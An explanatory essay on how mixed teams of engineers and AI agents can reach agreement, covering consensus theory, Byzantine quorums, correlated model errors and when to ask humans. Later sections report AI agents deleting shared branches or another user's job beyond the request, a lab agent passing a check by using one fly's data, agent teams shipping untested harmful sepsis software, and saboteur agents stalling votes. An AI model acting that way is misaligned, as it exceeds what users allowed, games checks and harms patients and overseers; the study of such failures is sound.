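# How mixed teams of humans and AI agents can reach agreement

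## What agreement requires when some members are human

In a mixed team, people and AI programs called agents make decisions together. Most such agents run on large language models, and they can read documents, use software tools and exchange messages with one another and with people. To agree, the team needs a consensus protocol, which is the set of rules by which it proposes options, exchanges messages, votes and commits to one decision.

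Most of the exact theory of rules for reaching agreement comes from distributed computing, the part of computer science that studies how separate machines cooperate by sending messages. Around 1980, researchers in the field began to ask what a group of processors can guarantee when some of them stop working or send nonsense. Much of the theory still applies when people replace a few of the processors, though sometimes with results those people would not expect.

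At a company that runs an online service, five AI agents and two engineers might have to decide whether to release an update this evening or hold it. The agents have looked at test results, security, speed, running costs and recent customer complaints. The engineers have read less of the code, but they know the customers. Each of the seven starts with an opinion, exchanges messages with the others, and records "release" or "hold", and the servers act on those records. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) describes a version of this problem in databases, where machines that have each handled part of a transaction must either all install its results or all discard them.

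### Agreement, validity and termination

Agreement is one of three conditions that a correct protocol meets. It means that all sound members, those that follow the rules and keep running, decide the same thing. Agreement fails if the security agent records "release" and the testing agent records "hold". If each passes its record to a different group of servers, customers run two versions of the software at once.

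Validity means that the decision is one the rules allow. If all seven members initially favour holding, but a bug in the vote-counting code leads them all to record "release", they reach agreement, but the decision is invalid because none of them wanted it.

Researchers define validity differently. Halpern and Vilaça (2020), in *Rational Consensus*, require the decided value to have been some member's initial preference. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, require only that if all members start with the same value, the group decides on it. These rules are equivalent when there are two options, but not when there is a third, such as a release to a tenth of the customers. If six members initially prefer release and one prefers hold, the group could settle on the partial release under Dwork and colleagues' rule, but not under Halpern and Vilaça's.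 Human committees often agree on a compromise that nobody initially preferred, so a mixed team has some reason to choose the looser rule. Neither rule ensures that the decision is wise. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, wanted their protocol to prevent a few traitors from making the group adopt a "bad plan", but they chose not to define that term.

Termination means that the group eventually makes a decision. It fails if the rules require all seven votes, six have come in, and the second engineer can't vote because she has lost her phone for good. The group then never decides on the update, even though nobody disagrees.

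### Protocol safety and liveness

Agreement and validity together give protocol safety, the guarantee that the group never commits to conflicting or disallowed decisions. Termination gives liveness, the guarantee that the group eventually decides. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this distinction, treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite opening has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

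A breach of protocol safety happens at a specific moment. Once half the servers have begun to install the update and the other half have a final order to hold, a later rollback can't undo the conflict. No such moment exists for a breach of liveness, because the missing vote might still arrive tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "the team decides eventually" into the safety property "the team decides by six o'clock", because a missed deadline is final. This is a stronger promise, and one slow colleague can break it.

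Safety and liveness also need different proofs, and tools for them have advanced unevenly. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an AI agent designed, implemented and verified a new consensus protocol for replicated databases in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199. The agent produced a machine-checked proof that the protocol, as modelled, is safe, but the verification does not yet cover liveness. People still supplied the failure model, the list of things that may go wrong, which is the hard part for a mixed team.

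### Faults and timing

The mildest fault on the list is the crash fault, in which a member stops responding. The most severe is the Byzantine fault, in which a member behaves arbitrarily, through error or malice. Between these two, Dwork and colleagues place the omission fault, in which a member follows the rules but some of its messages are lost.

Byzantine faults are much harder to handle because a faulty member can tell different people different things. Lamport and colleagues illustrate this with a commander and two lieutenants. The commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. With unsigned messages, no protocol for three members can tolerate one traitor. Tolerating such faults therefore takes a larger group or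 signatures that nobody can forge.

The failure model also includes assumptions about time. A synchronous system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and how much faster one member runs than another, so silence past the limit proves a fault. An asynchronous system has no such limits. In a partially synchronous system, limits exist, but the members either do not know them or cannot count on them until some unknown moment.

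### Why one silent member can block a decision

Fischer and colleagues proved that in an asynchronous system no deterministic protocol can guarantee both safety and a decision if even one member may crash. The result holds even when every message to a working member arrives exactly once and uncorrupted, no member lies, and only one member has to decide eventually. The members have no reliable clock and no other way to detect that a colleague has stopped.

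The other members cannot tell whether a silent member is slow or gone for good. Suppose the release is decided by simple majority, and six votes have come in, three for each side, but none from the second engineer. If she is gone for good and the others wait for her, they will wait forever. If they settle the tie as "hold", she may turn out to have been slow. She may already have counted the three votes for release, added her own and recorded "release", with the message announcing it still on its way.

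The proof shows that no cleverer voting rule exists, and it has two steps. The first shows that at least one starting position is open, meaning that both outcomes are still possible. The possible starting positions can be lined up from "all seven want hold" to "all seven want release", changing one member's opinion at a time. If every starting position already fixed the outcome, two neighbours in this line would lead to opposite results while differing in only one member's opinion. But if that member crashed before sending anything, the other six would see the same messages in both cases and have to decide the same way, which is a contradiction.

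The other step shows that an open situation can stay open. If every order of events ending with the delivery of a given waiting message settled the outcome, there would have to be a critical point at which a single member's action determined it. But that member could go silent at that point, and the rest, who must be able to decide without it, could not tell which outcome it had determined. So some order of events delivers the message and leaves both outcomes possible. If this repeats forever, every message arrives and every member keeps working, but the group never decides. No member crashes in this endless run, which is possible only because the group must allow for a crash.

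The endless run requires a very unlucky sequence of delays. Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching consensus in practice, either under more realistic assumptions about timing or with a weaker guarantee, such as termination with probability 1.

### How partial synchrony gets around the result

Dwork and colleagues made assumptions about message timing. In one version of their model, a maximum delay exists but the protocol designer does not know it. In the other, the designer knows the maximum, but it holds only from some unknown moment onward, which they call the global stabilization time. They require the protocol to be safe at all times, however unreliable message delivery is, but require a decision only once messages start arriving on time.

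Their protocol for crash and omission faults works in phases of four rounds, with a different member coordinating each phase:

1. Each member tells the coordinator which values it could accept.
2. If enough members accept some value, the coordinator proposes it, and every member that receives the proposal locks it.
3. The members who locked it reply, and with enough replies the coordinator decides.
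4. All members compare locks, and a member gives up its own on learning of an equally recent or newer lock on a different value.

Once a coordinator has decided "release", too many members are locked on "release" for "hold" to ever gather enough support. Late messages can waste a phase but cannot produce a conflicting decision. After stabilization, all sound members of a group of N decide within 4(N + 1) rounds, or 32 rounds for the seven-member release team.

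A delay limit that only has to hold eventually suits people, because nobody can promise that an engineer will always answer within ten minutes. It is much more plausible that both engineers will at some point be awake and at their desks long enough to finish. Dwork and colleagues note that once the limit starts to hold, it only has to last until the group has decided.

### Where people fit the fault model

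Human silence, delay and error all fit into the theory, but only loosely. An engineer's absence overnight is closer to an omission fault than to a crash fault, because in the standard definition a crashed processor never restarts, whereas she will be back at eight and expect her vote to count.

Even for machines, Dwork and colleagues reject handling delay by setting a time limit and treating any member that misses it as faulty. If the limit is too short, all the processors may soon count as faulty, and the guarantees do not cover what faulty members decide. In the release team, a five-minute limit might make both engineers count as faulty every evening. The five agents could then satisfy every formal condition by agreeing among themselves, and the protocol would report a consensus of all non-faulty members that included no human.

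Byzantine faults include errors made without malice. An engineer who writes "fine, ship it" to one agent and "let's wait for the database fix" to another has sent conflicting messages, like the treacherous commander, though she may have meant the same thing both times. AI agents have this problem too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that such teams communicate in natural language, which is ambiguous, and that their failures can be semantic and probabilistic, whereas classical models often assume well-defined failures.

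AI agents don't reliably agree when told to, either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was a saboteur or had a stake in the result. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus, and most failures were failures of liveness, in which the group ran out of rounds. With the better of the two models, telling agents that saboteurs might exist cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

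Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with real saboteurs and found that agreement could fail even where a working algorithm provably exists. When they had ordinary code discard the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Their saboteurs pushed towards the extremes, which this filter removes, so a subtler attacker might get past it.

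All of these were small models, and newer small models can do far better. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over who should take which goal without discussing them, and those running on Gemma 4 12B agreed 99.0% of the time. Results varied considerably by model, and high agreement did not mean that the agents' initial rankings of the goals were good. The safer design, then, is to put the protocol in code around the agents instead of in their instructions. Code can also enforce how the group collects and counts the engineers' votes, but it can do little about how the engineers decide what to vote for.

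### Preferences, second thoughts and authority

In the classical agreement problem, each member starts with an input value. Human members also have preferences about which value wins, and will sometimes bend the rules to get their way. Halpern and Vilaça studied groups in which every member has such preferences and the protocol must be fair, meaning that in a group of n, each working member's initial value has at least a 1/n chance of winning. They proved that if even one member may crash, no fair protocol is an ex post equilibrium, even in a synchronous system. In an ex post equilibrium, nobody could gain by deviating, even if they knew who would crash and what everyone wanted.

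Suppose one engineer in the release team wants to release, the other six members want to hold, and her connection is failing. If it fails before she sends anything, the rest cannot distinguish this from a team that unanimously wants to hold, so they must hold. If it fails late enough, fairness gives "release" some chance of being chosen. Between these two cases, there is a single message whose arrival gives "release" that chance. Whoever receives it wants to hold, and so gains by pretending that it never came. The team still reaches consensus, but that member has influenced the result.

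Halpern and Vilaça find an equilibrium when members must rely on probabilities, under certain conditions on those probabilities. It depends on the threat that a member who detects cheating can prevent any consensus. The threat works because they assume that everyone prefers any decision to none, which is doubtful for a software release. If the team never decides, the old version keeps running, so the threat wouldn't deter an engineer who wants to hold the release.

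People also change their minds, often for good reasons, and in this respect AI agents are more like people than like processors. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 spots its error and switches to 13, the correct answer, which then has the majority. A protocol that stopped at the first majority would have committed to 17. How often agents change their answers depends on the model. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers after an exchange and rose from 43% to 79% correct, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer.

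Ruan and colleagues therefore make the protocol wait until a majority has proved stable. They also allow a series of answers instead of one final value, provided that quality never falls. That makes sense for mathematics, where some answers are simply better. It suits a release less well, because the engineers and the agents may weigh downtime against delay differently, and servers cannot install a series of answers. In the model of Fischer and colleagues, a decision is "write-once". For a mixed team, this suggests that members should reconsider before they commit, and that an engineer who finds a fault afterwards needs a new decision to roll back.

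The remaining difference is authority. In Lamport and colleagues' problem, every loyal lieutenant must obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal, but the commander has no further power after sending it. An engineer who is responsible for the service may expect to be able to stop a release that the other six members have approved. A team can write some of this authority into its validity condition, for instance by allowing "release" only with an engineer's approval. This weakens liveness, because while both engineers are asleep, the five agents can at most agree to hold, no matter how good the update is.

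### Two goals that share the word consensus

In distributed computing, consensus means that all non-faulty members record the same value, while in ordinary speech it means that the people involved accept the outcome. A team can have one without the other. All seven members may record "release" even though nobody has addressed one engineer's worry about lost customer data. Or everybody may be content to release while one agent still has "hold" recorded because a message was dropped.

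The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses consensus in the everyday sense. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that its working groups hum instead of voting because the body is not supposed to run on majority rule. Lack of disagreement matters more to the IETF than agreement, and a group reaches rough consensus once it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. Resnick therefore claims that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five for and a hundred against might be. No quorum rule would produce that result, because rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections.

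Members can also accept a decision while favouring different options. In *Two concepts of agreement* (2002), the political philosopher Christian List distinguishes agreement on the substance from agreement at a higher level. *Deliberation and agreement* describes this higher level as agreement on how to conceive of the problem, and argues that a group can make a meaningful collective decision without agreeing on the substance. The engineers might still prefer different outcomes but agree that the question is how much risk of downtime an earlier fix is worth. Seven identical votes are not evidence that they agree on the question, so a team that wants acceptance as well as matching records also has to keep track of objections and replies.

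## Setting the membership, the votes and the quorum

A quorum is the set or number of members whose votes are enough to commit a decision. For the release team of seven, a simple majority of four is enough if members fail only by falling silent, because any two groups of four share at least one member, and that member won't vote for both decisions. Four votes are not enough if a member can commit a Byzantine fault. Suppose three members vote to release, three vote to hold, and a faulty agent sends "release" to the first three and "hold" to the others. Each group then counts four votes for its own choice, so the first commits to releasing and the second to holding.

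### How many votes a decision needs

Let n be the number of members, f the number that may be Byzantine, and q the size of the quorum. Two requirements limit q:

- For liveness, the sound members must be able to decide even if the faulty ones never vote, so q can be at most n − f.
- For protocol safety, two conflicting decisions must never both reach a quorum. Two groups of q members overlap in at least 2q − n members. In the worst case all f faulty members are in the overlap and vote both ways, so the overlap must contain at least f + 1 members. One of them is then sound, and a sound member doesn't vote both ways.

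Setting q to its highest permitted value, n − f, turns the second requirement into 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. A group of exactly 3f + 1 members needs a quorum of 2f + 1.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains the same bound by counting replies. A member can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f colleagues may have failed. But the silent colleagues may only be slow, and f of the replies received could then come from faulty members. The sound replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f. Signatures don't lower this bound when messages can be arbitrarily late, because they can't show whether a silent member has failed.

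A team of seven can tolerate two faulty members (f = 2) and needs a quorum of five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so if at most two members are faulty, the groups share at least one who is not. Adding an eighth or ninth member raises the quorum to six, but the team can still tolerate only two faulty members. Tolerating three takes ten members and a quorum of seven.

A member cannot safely record a decision as soon as it counts five votes, as zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus* explains. Suppose the testing agent casts the fifth vote for release and records the decision, but its vote never reaches the others. They see only four votes, run out of time, start again and settle on "hold". Protocols for 3f + 1 members therefore add a second round. A member that has seen five votes announces this, and it records the decision only after five such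 announcements. Any five members who later start again will include a sound one who made the announcement and can pass on the votes. An engineer still needs to vote only once, because her software can send the announcement for her.

### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

For a team of fixed size, a larger quorum strengthens protocol safety and weakens liveness. Conflicting decisions become possible once 2q − n members are Byzantine, and the team cannot reach a decision once more than n − q are silent. The table applies these limits to the release team and includes three rules that treat the engineers differently from the agents.

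| Rule | Byzantine members it tolerates without conflicting decisions | Silent members it tolerates without getting stuck | Can the five agents decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: four votes | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Two-thirds supermajority: five votes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Six votes | 4 | 1 | No |
| Unanimity: seven votes | 6 | 0 | No |
| Five votes, at least one from an engineer | 2 | 2, unless they are the two engineers | No |
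| Two votes per engineer, six of nine needed | Two agents or one engineer | Three agents, or one engineer and one agent | No |
| Separate majorities: three agents and both engineers | 2 | Two agents, but no engineer | No |

Under unanimity, a single Byzantine member can block everything by staying silent, even though unanimity looks strongest in the first column. Among the rules that depend only on the number of votes, requiring five votes is the only one that tolerates two faulty members however they misbehave.

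It also lets the five agents release the update while both engineers are asleep or voting to hold it. This is possible because the calculation treats members as interchangeable and assumes that no more than two of them fail. If all five agents run on the same language model and misread the same log file, five members are faulty, and the guarantee no longer applies because it covers only two.

Castro and Liskov explicitly assume that members fail independently. To make this plausible for servers, they recommend that each run different software and have a different password and administrator. Even separately written programs may not be independent enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary with the same title as their paper, points out that many developers make similar mistakes in similar places. Five agents built on one model are closer to five copies of one program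 than to five separately written programs.

### Requiring an engineer's vote

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) treats a quorum system as a list of particular sets of members, which need not include every set of a given size. It describes the possible failures by listing the groups that might fail together, such as servers with identical software. The release team can use this approach to require five votes, including at least one from an engineer. Any two such quorums still share at least three members, so any two Byzantine members still can't cause conflicting decisions. If all five agents make the same mistake, they can no longer release the update unless an engineer also votes for it. A plain quorum of six would also require an engineer's vote, but the team would then stall whenever two agents were down.

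The drawback is that the team depends on the engineers being available. If each engineer answers in time with probability 0.8, independently of the other, at least one is available 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time. Both are available only 0.8² = 64% of the time, so a rule that requires both would fail more than a third of the time. Engineers who share a time zone and a holiday calendar will probably be absent together more often than independence implies. If they were always absent together, either rule would work 80% of the time, so a team that wants 96% availability has to stagger its engineers' hours.

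Requiring one engineer protects against a mistake that all five agents make in the same way, but not against five agents that send different messages to different people. Four agents and the first engineer could commit "release" while the same four agents and the second engineer commit "hold", since the two quorums share only agents. Choosing different quorums can't solve this unless the team gives up the ability to decide when either engineer is absent. Keeping that ability requires one quorum without the first engineer and another without the second, and those two can share only agents. The team then has to rely on at least one of the shared agents being sound.

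### Separate majorities and weighted votes

Separate majorities require more than half of the agents and more than half of the people. With two engineers, that means both, and both are available only 64% of the time. With three engineers, at least two are available 89.6% of the time on the same assumptions, and any two majorities of them share at least one engineer. As long as that engineer doesn't vote for both of two conflicting decisions, the team can't make both, even if every agent is Byzantine. The team can still get stuck if fewer than three agents are working.

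Separate majorities also stop a company from diluting the human vote by accident. A company can easily start another agent, and each one adds to the head count. With eight agents and two engineers, the quorum is seven, so the agents can reach it without either engineer. A team that counts heads therefore needs a fixed list of members and a reason for including each agent. Some blockchains work without such a list. *Federated Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by García-Pérez and Gotsman, describes how each participant in the Stellar network chooses whom to trust, and how quorums arise from those choices. A company that knows its own staff and agents has less need for this approach.

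Weighted votes are more flexible. If each engineer has two votes and a decision needs six of the nine, the agents can't decide alone, but both engineers and any two agents can. The same overlap argument applies to votes instead of members, so two groups with six votes each share at least three. If an engineer and an agent both tell different members different things, their three votes are enough to produce conflicting decisions. The team would have avoided this under the plain five-vote rule. Extra votes increase the effect of an engineer's errors as well as her good judgement.

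A team can also weight votes by each member's record. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe an earlier system in which an agent's vote counts in proportion to its reputation and a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the weight. They object that a poor proposal can reach any such quorum. In their example, seven agents each have an answer, and the leader's mediocre answer wins four votes although better ones exist. The group never compares the alternatives because it votes on one proposal at a time.

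In one system, some agents write answers in parallel and others score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the scores is smallest, so a dishonest minority of scorers can't move the result far. The method is useful when there are many candidate answers. It helps less with a choice between "release" and "hold", where the danger is that most of the agents make the same mistake.

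### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the agents always err together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the second and third agents add nothing. The difference grows with the size of the group. With five such agents, the chance that all of them are wrong about a release is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent and 1 in 10 if they always err together.

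Real agents fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts it, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two members each err 10% of the time, the chance that both err on the same decision is 1% when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 10% when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). A correlation of 0.3 raises the chance to 3.7%, almost four times the chance with independent errors.

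### How often language models err together

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Shared errors were more common among models from the same company. They were also more common among more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Replacing every agent with a more accurate one may therefore reduce the team's errors but make the agents less independent of one another.

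Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how this affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent votes would have reached about 94%.

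Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, the release team's five agents would be worth about two independent votes, and adding more agents could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity among the agents is weaker evidence than it looks.

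The annotators often disagreed on these items, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably defensible readings. On a task with clearer answers, the shortfall from independent voting was 7.6 percentage points instead of 22. But the effective number of votes hardly changed, at 2.48. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the first task was 5.79. This is some reason to value an engineer's vote even if she is no more accurate than an agent.

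Correlations between pairs of agents can also understate how often the whole group fails. Suppose three agents each answer half of all questions wrong. In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and only one agent is wrong on each remaining quarter, a different one each time. In the other case, no agent is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each remaining quarter. The errors of every pair have zero correlation in both cases, but all three agents fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and never in the second.

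Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models were wrong together on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. No vote among those models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems, because a vote can only pick an answer that a member has given. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems. A program graded the answers against a key, and errors in the key would also make every model look wrong at once, so the true figure may be lower.

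The usual remedy, buying agents from different companies, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when their quality was equal, so variety is still worth having as long as the team doesn't accept a worse agent to get it.

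A team can look for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It missed every case in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers were consistent. The release team could ask its agents whether the update is safe and, in a separate conversation, whether it is unsafe, but consistent answers would not rule out a shared mistake.

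### Whether agents reach a quorum at all

All of this assumes the agents manage to vote for something. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues on agreeing on a number, agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of the runs without any saboteur. Each agent started with a random number. In every round it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The consensus was valid only if every honest agent then held the same number and that number had been an agent's starting number.

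Larger groups did worse, with success falling from 46.6% of runs with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Adding even one saboteur to a group of eight honest agents made the success rate collapse, although a group of nine should tolerate two. The saboteurs rarely got the group to accept an invalid value. They mostly kept it talking until time ran out, which damaged liveness but left protocol safety largely intact.

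The choice of model made more difference than the size of the group. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a team built on today's much stronger models would perform. The agents also had to work out for themselves when they had agreed, though ordinary code can check this without error.

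### Filtering out extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas gave code a larger role. Their filter comes from classical research on groups of machines that must settle on a number, and it runs before each honest agent makes its next proposal:

1. The agent's software collects the numbers that all members proposed in the last round.
2. It sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It deletes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the number of faulty members the team wants to tolerate.
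4. It shows the remaining numbers to the language model, which proposes a new one.

Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two saboteurs propose 1 and 49. With f = 2, the software deletes 1, 20, 26 and 49, and the agent sees only 22, 23 and 25. A saboteur that proposes 24 can pass the filter but does little harm. A faulty number that passes always lies within the range of the honest ones. If it were higher than all of them, the f deleted numbers above it would have to be faulty too, making f + 1 faulty members.

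The experiments used 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. At the standard setting for randomness, four saboteurs cut the success rate to 30%, and the filter restored it to 100%. At a higher setting, the filter raised the rate from 0% to 90%. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs. The team doesn't need to know the exact number of saboteurs. With the filter set to tolerate six, the agents agreed in every run, whether there were four, two or no saboteurs. Without the filter, they agreed in 20%, 30% and 60% of runs, respectively. The improvement without any saboteurs suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing a weak model less scattered numbers.

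The filter did much less on a sparser network, where each agent heard from only some of the others and honest agents already agreed most of the time. It also requires options that lie on a scale. The release team could use it to settle what share of customers should get the update first, but it would be a mistake to filter everyone's proposals. Suppose the agents propose between 40% and 60%, and both engineers propose 0% because they know that a major customer is about to launch a product. The software would delete both engineers' proposals as extremes. Their proposals rest on contextual judgement, which is a person's use of knowledge about the case that the agents' inputs or the written rules leave out, and proposals of this kind will often look like outliers. It makes more sense to filter the agents' numbers and count the engineers' separately.

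### Voting compared with talking until agents agree

A decision rule sets more than the number of votes. Agents can vote among several finished answers, or they can revise one shared answer until enough of them accept it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules of these two types while keeping everything else the same. Three agents with different expert roles, all running on Llama 3 8B, discussed questions from six test sets.

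Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents accepted an answer. Under the four voting rules, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked, or divided 25 points among them. On average, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on tests of knowledge and 13.2 points lower on tests of reasoning. Voting's lead on the reasoning tests varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension to only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

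The level of agreement required made little difference to the scores. This is weaker evidence about supermajorities than it seems, because in a group of three, two votes exceed both 50% and 66%. Stricter rules did help with reading questions that had no answer in the text. A release decision can resemble such a question when none of the options is good, and a high quorum may then keep the agents from choosing one anyway.

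Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents tended to approve everything, which produced ties. A team that asks its agents whether they could live with each option is likely to have the same problem, at least with models of this kind. The agents also did slightly worse the longer they talked before voting. When each drafted an answer alone before reading the others', accuracy rose by up to 3.3%. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, since agents become even less independent once they have read one another's answers.

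### Who checks the whole decision

In the release team, each agent has examined one part of the update. Five votes for release may therefore mean only that five parts look fine separately, and nobody may have tested them together. People in groups tend to leave a problem to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. AI agents show the same tendency.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. Each had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals that could not both be met: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the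 five models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model showed the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

The researchers then had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across the models, the single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished software, found a harmful result and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for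 part of the gap with only one model.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't consistently close the gap on either task. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't help on the sepsis task. The best results came when the manager both wrote down what the finished system had to achieve for safety and named one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the code. Teams with both measures matched a single agent on the sepsis task and came close on the news task with four of the five models.

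These teams divided up work instead of voting and included no people, so the result applies to the release team only by analogy. If the analogy holds, the release team should name one member who must test the whole update before the vote and has the power to fix any problems found. If that member is an agent, the quorum should still include an engineer, because an agent may overlook the same flaws as other agents running on the same model.

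## Choosing which decisions go to humans

An engineer in the quorum has a vote on the release. Before that vote, the agents make hundreds of smaller decisions, such as which files to change, which tests to run and which servers to try the update on. She can't look at all of them, so the protocol has to specify which ones go to her.

### Contextual judgement

The main reason to ask a person is to get a judgement that takes context into account, such as the engineers' knowledge that a major customer is about to launch a product. This judgement matters most when the agents have followed the rules correctly and the person is still right to object.

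Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a case with Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on one program). The agent found old branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them permanently. The request could have included those branches, but the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

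*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a subtler case from a biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Their test accepted any answer close enough to the right figures, and the agent's answer passed. The lead researcher then discovered that the agent had used one fly's data for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. The test did not check whether the agent had followed the laboratory's norm of averaging each fly's speed first and then averaging across the flies, which preserves the variation between them.

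The release team could face a similar problem. Suppose its rules let the agents release an update whenever every test passes and the servers are running normally. Both conditions hold this evening, but an engineer knows that if payments break, nobody can repair them until morning, because the only colleague who understands the payment system is on a plane.

In all three cases, the person can name a fact the agents lacked or a purpose the rule failed to serve. This distinguishes contextual judgement from a hunch or a general distrust of AI. It also lets the team learn from an objection, for instance by adding a rule that someone who understands payments must be reachable. People can then focus on the cases nobody foresaw.

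### Four grounds for asking

Agents have a reason to ask a human when they would otherwise have to guess at missing context. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared group of computers, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. A protocol can catch this kind of gap automatically, because the agent filled in a name that the user never gave.

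Other gaps are harder to detect. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands. When the agent asked to display a programmer's personal settings file, 45.9% of players approved. The command is harmless unless the programmer keeps passwords in that file, and players can't tell from the command whether that is the case.

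When values conflict, a person should decide, even if everyone has the same information. The engineers and agents may agree on the chance of downtime and still disagree about whether an earlier fix is worth it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that such questions often have several reasonable answers, and that the choice depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it. But the person's answer may not be independent of the agent's. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that the 50 analysts they studied took the side randomly assigned to their agent on 86% of analytical decisions.

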